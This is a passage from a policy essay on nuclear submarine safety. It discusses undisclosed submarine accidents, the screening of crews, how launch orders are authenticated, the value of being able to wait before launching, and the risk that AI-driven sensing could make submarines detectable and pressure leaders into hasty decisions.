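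*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the House Armed Services Committee's longer version of the panel's report, states that no American accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion and that none had scattered plutonium since 1968. The panel praised this record but was troubled that officials had failed to address serious problems for at least a decade after learning of them. It recommended "red teams" that would challenge each design and could go directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy if the designers wouldn't listen.

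Rickover had refused to save weight by thinning his reactors' shielding. The officials who chose the explosive for the Trident missile, which is carried on the same submarines as the reactors, faced a similar choice and accepted a smaller safety margin to gain range.

### Two accidents that governments didn't announce

In early February 2009 the British missile submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* collided under the Atlantic, as both navies confirmed. *British-French Nuclear-armed Submarine Collision Disclosed* (Rivers, 2009) quotes the British naval chief's assurance that the collision happened at very low speed and didn't compromise nuclear safety. That assurance is harder to check, but it is plausible because *Vanguard* got home with dents and scrapes. According to The Independent, the French boat lost its sonar dome, which is used to detect other submarines.

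France first said on 6 February that its submarine had hit a submerged object, perhaps a shipping container. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nuclear subs collided in Atlantic this month* (2009) reports that confirmation of the collision came only after the British press broke the story, whereas The Independent credits details on the French Navy's website. The French crew may not have known what they had hit, but the first account did lasting damage to official credibility. Remiller, in *Question écrite n° 74337*, a written question from a member of the French parliament, cited it as a reason to doubt the government's public account of a trawler's sinking in 2004.

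The other case is a reported dive by a British missile submarine in about 2022. According to press reports in November 2023, a depth gauge failed as the boat was heading out on patrol, and it sank towards a dangerous depth until the crew noticed another gauge. Some people call this the HMS *Vanguard* incident, but officials have never named the boat, which belonged to the Vanguard class of four. *Vanguard* was in a long refit until 2023, so if the reported date is right, the boat was probably one of her sister ships.

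In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), a defence minister refused to comment. Two days later another minister, James Heappey, told MPs that "a second gauge was able to avert what was reported to be imminent". In the official transcript, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Armed Forces Readiness* (2023), he accepted that a backup gauge had helped, but described the danger only as "reported" and gave no depth or date. Breaking Defense's *Second depth gauge saved UK Vanguard nuclear sub diving dangerously low* (2023) goes further than the transcript by treating his words as confirmation that the boat was heading for a dangerous depth.

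Neither accident involved a launch, but both give reason to doubt that the record is complete. The public learned of them through the press, and a less dramatic mistake in a missile compartment would be easier to keep secret.

### Screening and inspection

The Navy's Personnel Reliability Program also screens the people who handle nuclear weapons. A commander reviews each candidate's medical, personnel and security records before certifying him, and colleagues must report later signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking or debt. The commander can take anybody off nuclear duties at once. Rickover's interviewers wanted logical thinkers, but the program is mainly meant to find reasons not to trust someone, so a steady sailor can pass without being a sharp thinker.

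A sailor who asks for help with depression may lose the job he is trained for, which gives him a reason not to ask. In 2014, after the cheating at the Malmstrom missile base, retired general Larry Welch and retired admiral John Harvey reviewed the nuclear forces for the Pentagon. They found that heavy inspection had led units to focus on flawless paperwork and rely less on supervisors' judgement of their people.

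On the weapons side, the Navy also has to rely more on inspection, because a crew can show its skill only in drills, inspections and occasional test launches. Some of these launches closely resemble a real one. In one kind of evaluation for Strategic Command, a submarine fires test missiles while still carrying live ones.

Inspectors want a reactor watch to show doubt, because shutting down a reactor when something looks wrong is usually safe for the reactor. In a launch drill, they want the crew to reject a faulty message, but they would also fail a crew that hesitated over a valid one.

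### An order nobody aboard can judge

The checks on a launch order test only whether it came from the President, not whether the President was right to give it. Lyman points out that separate organisations create and deliver the two codes, which come together only at the top of the command system. The codes are therefore not independent at the point where a mistaken decision would start, and a President who orders a launch because of a false warning will send both.

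A submarine crew can do little to prevent a launch ordered because of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the launch-scoring model raises one false alarm every ten years, and that one in 1,000 of them leads to a launch order. That makes one mistaken order every 10,000 years. If a forged order would fool a crew once in a million years, mistaken orders would be 100 times as common as successful forgeries, and a perfect defence against forgery would prevent only about 1 percent of wrongful launches. Better drill wouldn't help, because a crew that carried out 99.9 percent of valid orders instead of 99 percent would also carry out slightly more of the mistaken ones.

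A reactor operator's error endangers one boat, but a mistaken launch order would go to every boat it named, and their crews would work through the same steps at the same time.

The crew couldn't tell whether AI had played any part in the decision to launch. The message contains the forces, targets and time, but not the reasons. An order from a President whose officers had checked every radar would look the same as one from a President who had trusted a screen showing 99.99 percent confidence. The crew also couldn't tell if the software used before the order was sent had become safer or more dangerous.

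The procedure leaves a little room for judgement. Lyman writes that, at least before 1997, the message also had to make sense in the context when it arrived. A captain might well hesitate over an order to destroy a friendly country. But receiving an order in a calm week would be weak evidence that it was mistaken, because a surprise attack could also come in a calm week. The commander of USS *Pennsylvania* told Sagalyn that nobody aboard wanted a launch, but "if tasked, we are going to execute that mission".

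In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch land-based missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane President. His superiors decided that a launch officer didn't need to know, and the Air Force eventually discharged him.

An incident during the Cuban missile crisis is only limited support for giving crews more say. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to surface. Her captain reportedly thought war had begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. The story depends mostly on one crew member's recollection, and other Soviet officers have disputed parts of it. Even if it is accurate, a second opinion could correct the captain because he was out of touch with Moscow and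 was interpreting the evidence himself, whereas an American crew with a valid order has no evidence to reinterpret.

The Navy has good reasons for this design. A captain under radio silence knows less than the President's advisers and can't call a radar site to check a warning. If each captain judged the war for himself, some would fire and others wouldn't, and an enemy might risk an attack because of that. Civilian control would also mean little if officers could overrule a President's decision whenever they doubted the grounds for it. But the submarine force's discipline is therefore no evidence that the whole system is safe, because a disciplined crew makes the outcome worse if the warning is false.

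### Time to wait

The submarines contribute most to safety by being hidden. A country whose missiles would survive an attack doesn't have to fire them on warning. Its leader can wait for radar data, and then wait to see whether anything lands. In the invented example, 99 of every 100 alarms are false, and waiting half an hour would expose every false one without anybody needing to understand the model.

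In Perrow's terms, hidden submarines loosen the coupling between a warning and a response. They let leaders wait, much as a reactor operator can shut down the reactor while he works out what went wrong. Although a real attack could destroy the land-based missiles and kill the leaders while they wait, waiting can't start a war by mistake.

Weinstein used this argument in the 1980s against relying on land-based missiles. He feared that a President who expected to lose most of his forces would feel pressure to "use or lose" them. The United States still has about 400 land-based missiles in silos at locations its rivals know. They are also quick to fire. The launch sequence for the older Minuteman II took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. A President with both land-based and submarine-launched missiles can wait, but he would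 be giving up the missiles in the silos, and his advisers might urge him not to.

William Perry, Defense Secretary under President Clinton, argued in 2016 that the country should scrap its land-based missiles for this reason. Their defenders reply that an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads against the silos, and that the missiles are insurance in case someone learns to find submarines. The government stated in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. Under that policy a President may wait, but he could still decide to launch with six minutes left.

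Communications are another weak point. The U.S. Naval Institute (1988) published a warning that Soviet weapons couldn't reach submarines at sea but could destroy some of the stations that sent them orders. A submarine that survives but can't receive an order is useless for retaliation, so a leader who feared losing those links might also feel pressure to hurry. Weinstein answered that aircraft, ships and ground stations could all relay an order, and that an attack would leave some radio bands working.

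In Britain, each prime minister writes a sealed letter that tells a submarine's commander what to do if the government has been destroyed, according to *Letters of last resort*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. This removes the need to hurry, because retaliation no longer depends on a leader surviving. But the commander must judge whether his country still exists. The American system keeps that kind of judgement off the boat, because a crew can't open the safe without the outside code.

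### If submarines stopped being hidden

AI could take away the extra time by making submarines easier to find. The former officials interviewed by ChinaTalk discussed whether future AI might make the oceans "transparent". Forces News' *Could New Technology Compromise Britain's Nuclear Submarines?* reported that British MPs had asked two defence contractors about the threat from underwater drones. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that submarines would probably become detectable by the 2050s, whatever their designers did.

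There are reasons to doubt this will happen soon. Weinstein put the patrol area of the Trident boats at 2 million square miles. A drone that could detect a very quiet submarine 5 miles away would cover about 79 square miles, so an enemy would need more than 25,000 of them working at once. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise, but a sensor still has to be near enough to record it. In the 2009 collision, two modern submarines with good sonar apparently got close enough to touch without either noticing the other.

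An enemy could try to follow American missile submarines from their only two bases, in Washington State and Georgia, instead of searching the whole ocean for them. To remove the President's reason to wait, it would have to keep track of nearly all of them. If nine boats were at sea and the enemy had an independent 50 percent chance of tracking each one, it would have a 0.2 percent chance of tracking all nine. At 90 percent per boat, that chance rises to 39 percent. A breakthrough in sensing would probably expose many boats at once, so the real danger could rise faster than this. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, so it has much less protection from numbers.

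Leaders can feel rushed even without proof that their submarines are exposed. Suppose an opaque model that analysed ocean sensors reported that a rival had located most of the fleet. The submarines couldn't confirm this, because they may not know they are being followed and they keep radio silence. A President might then feel he had to decide within minutes, based on a second score that nobody could explain.
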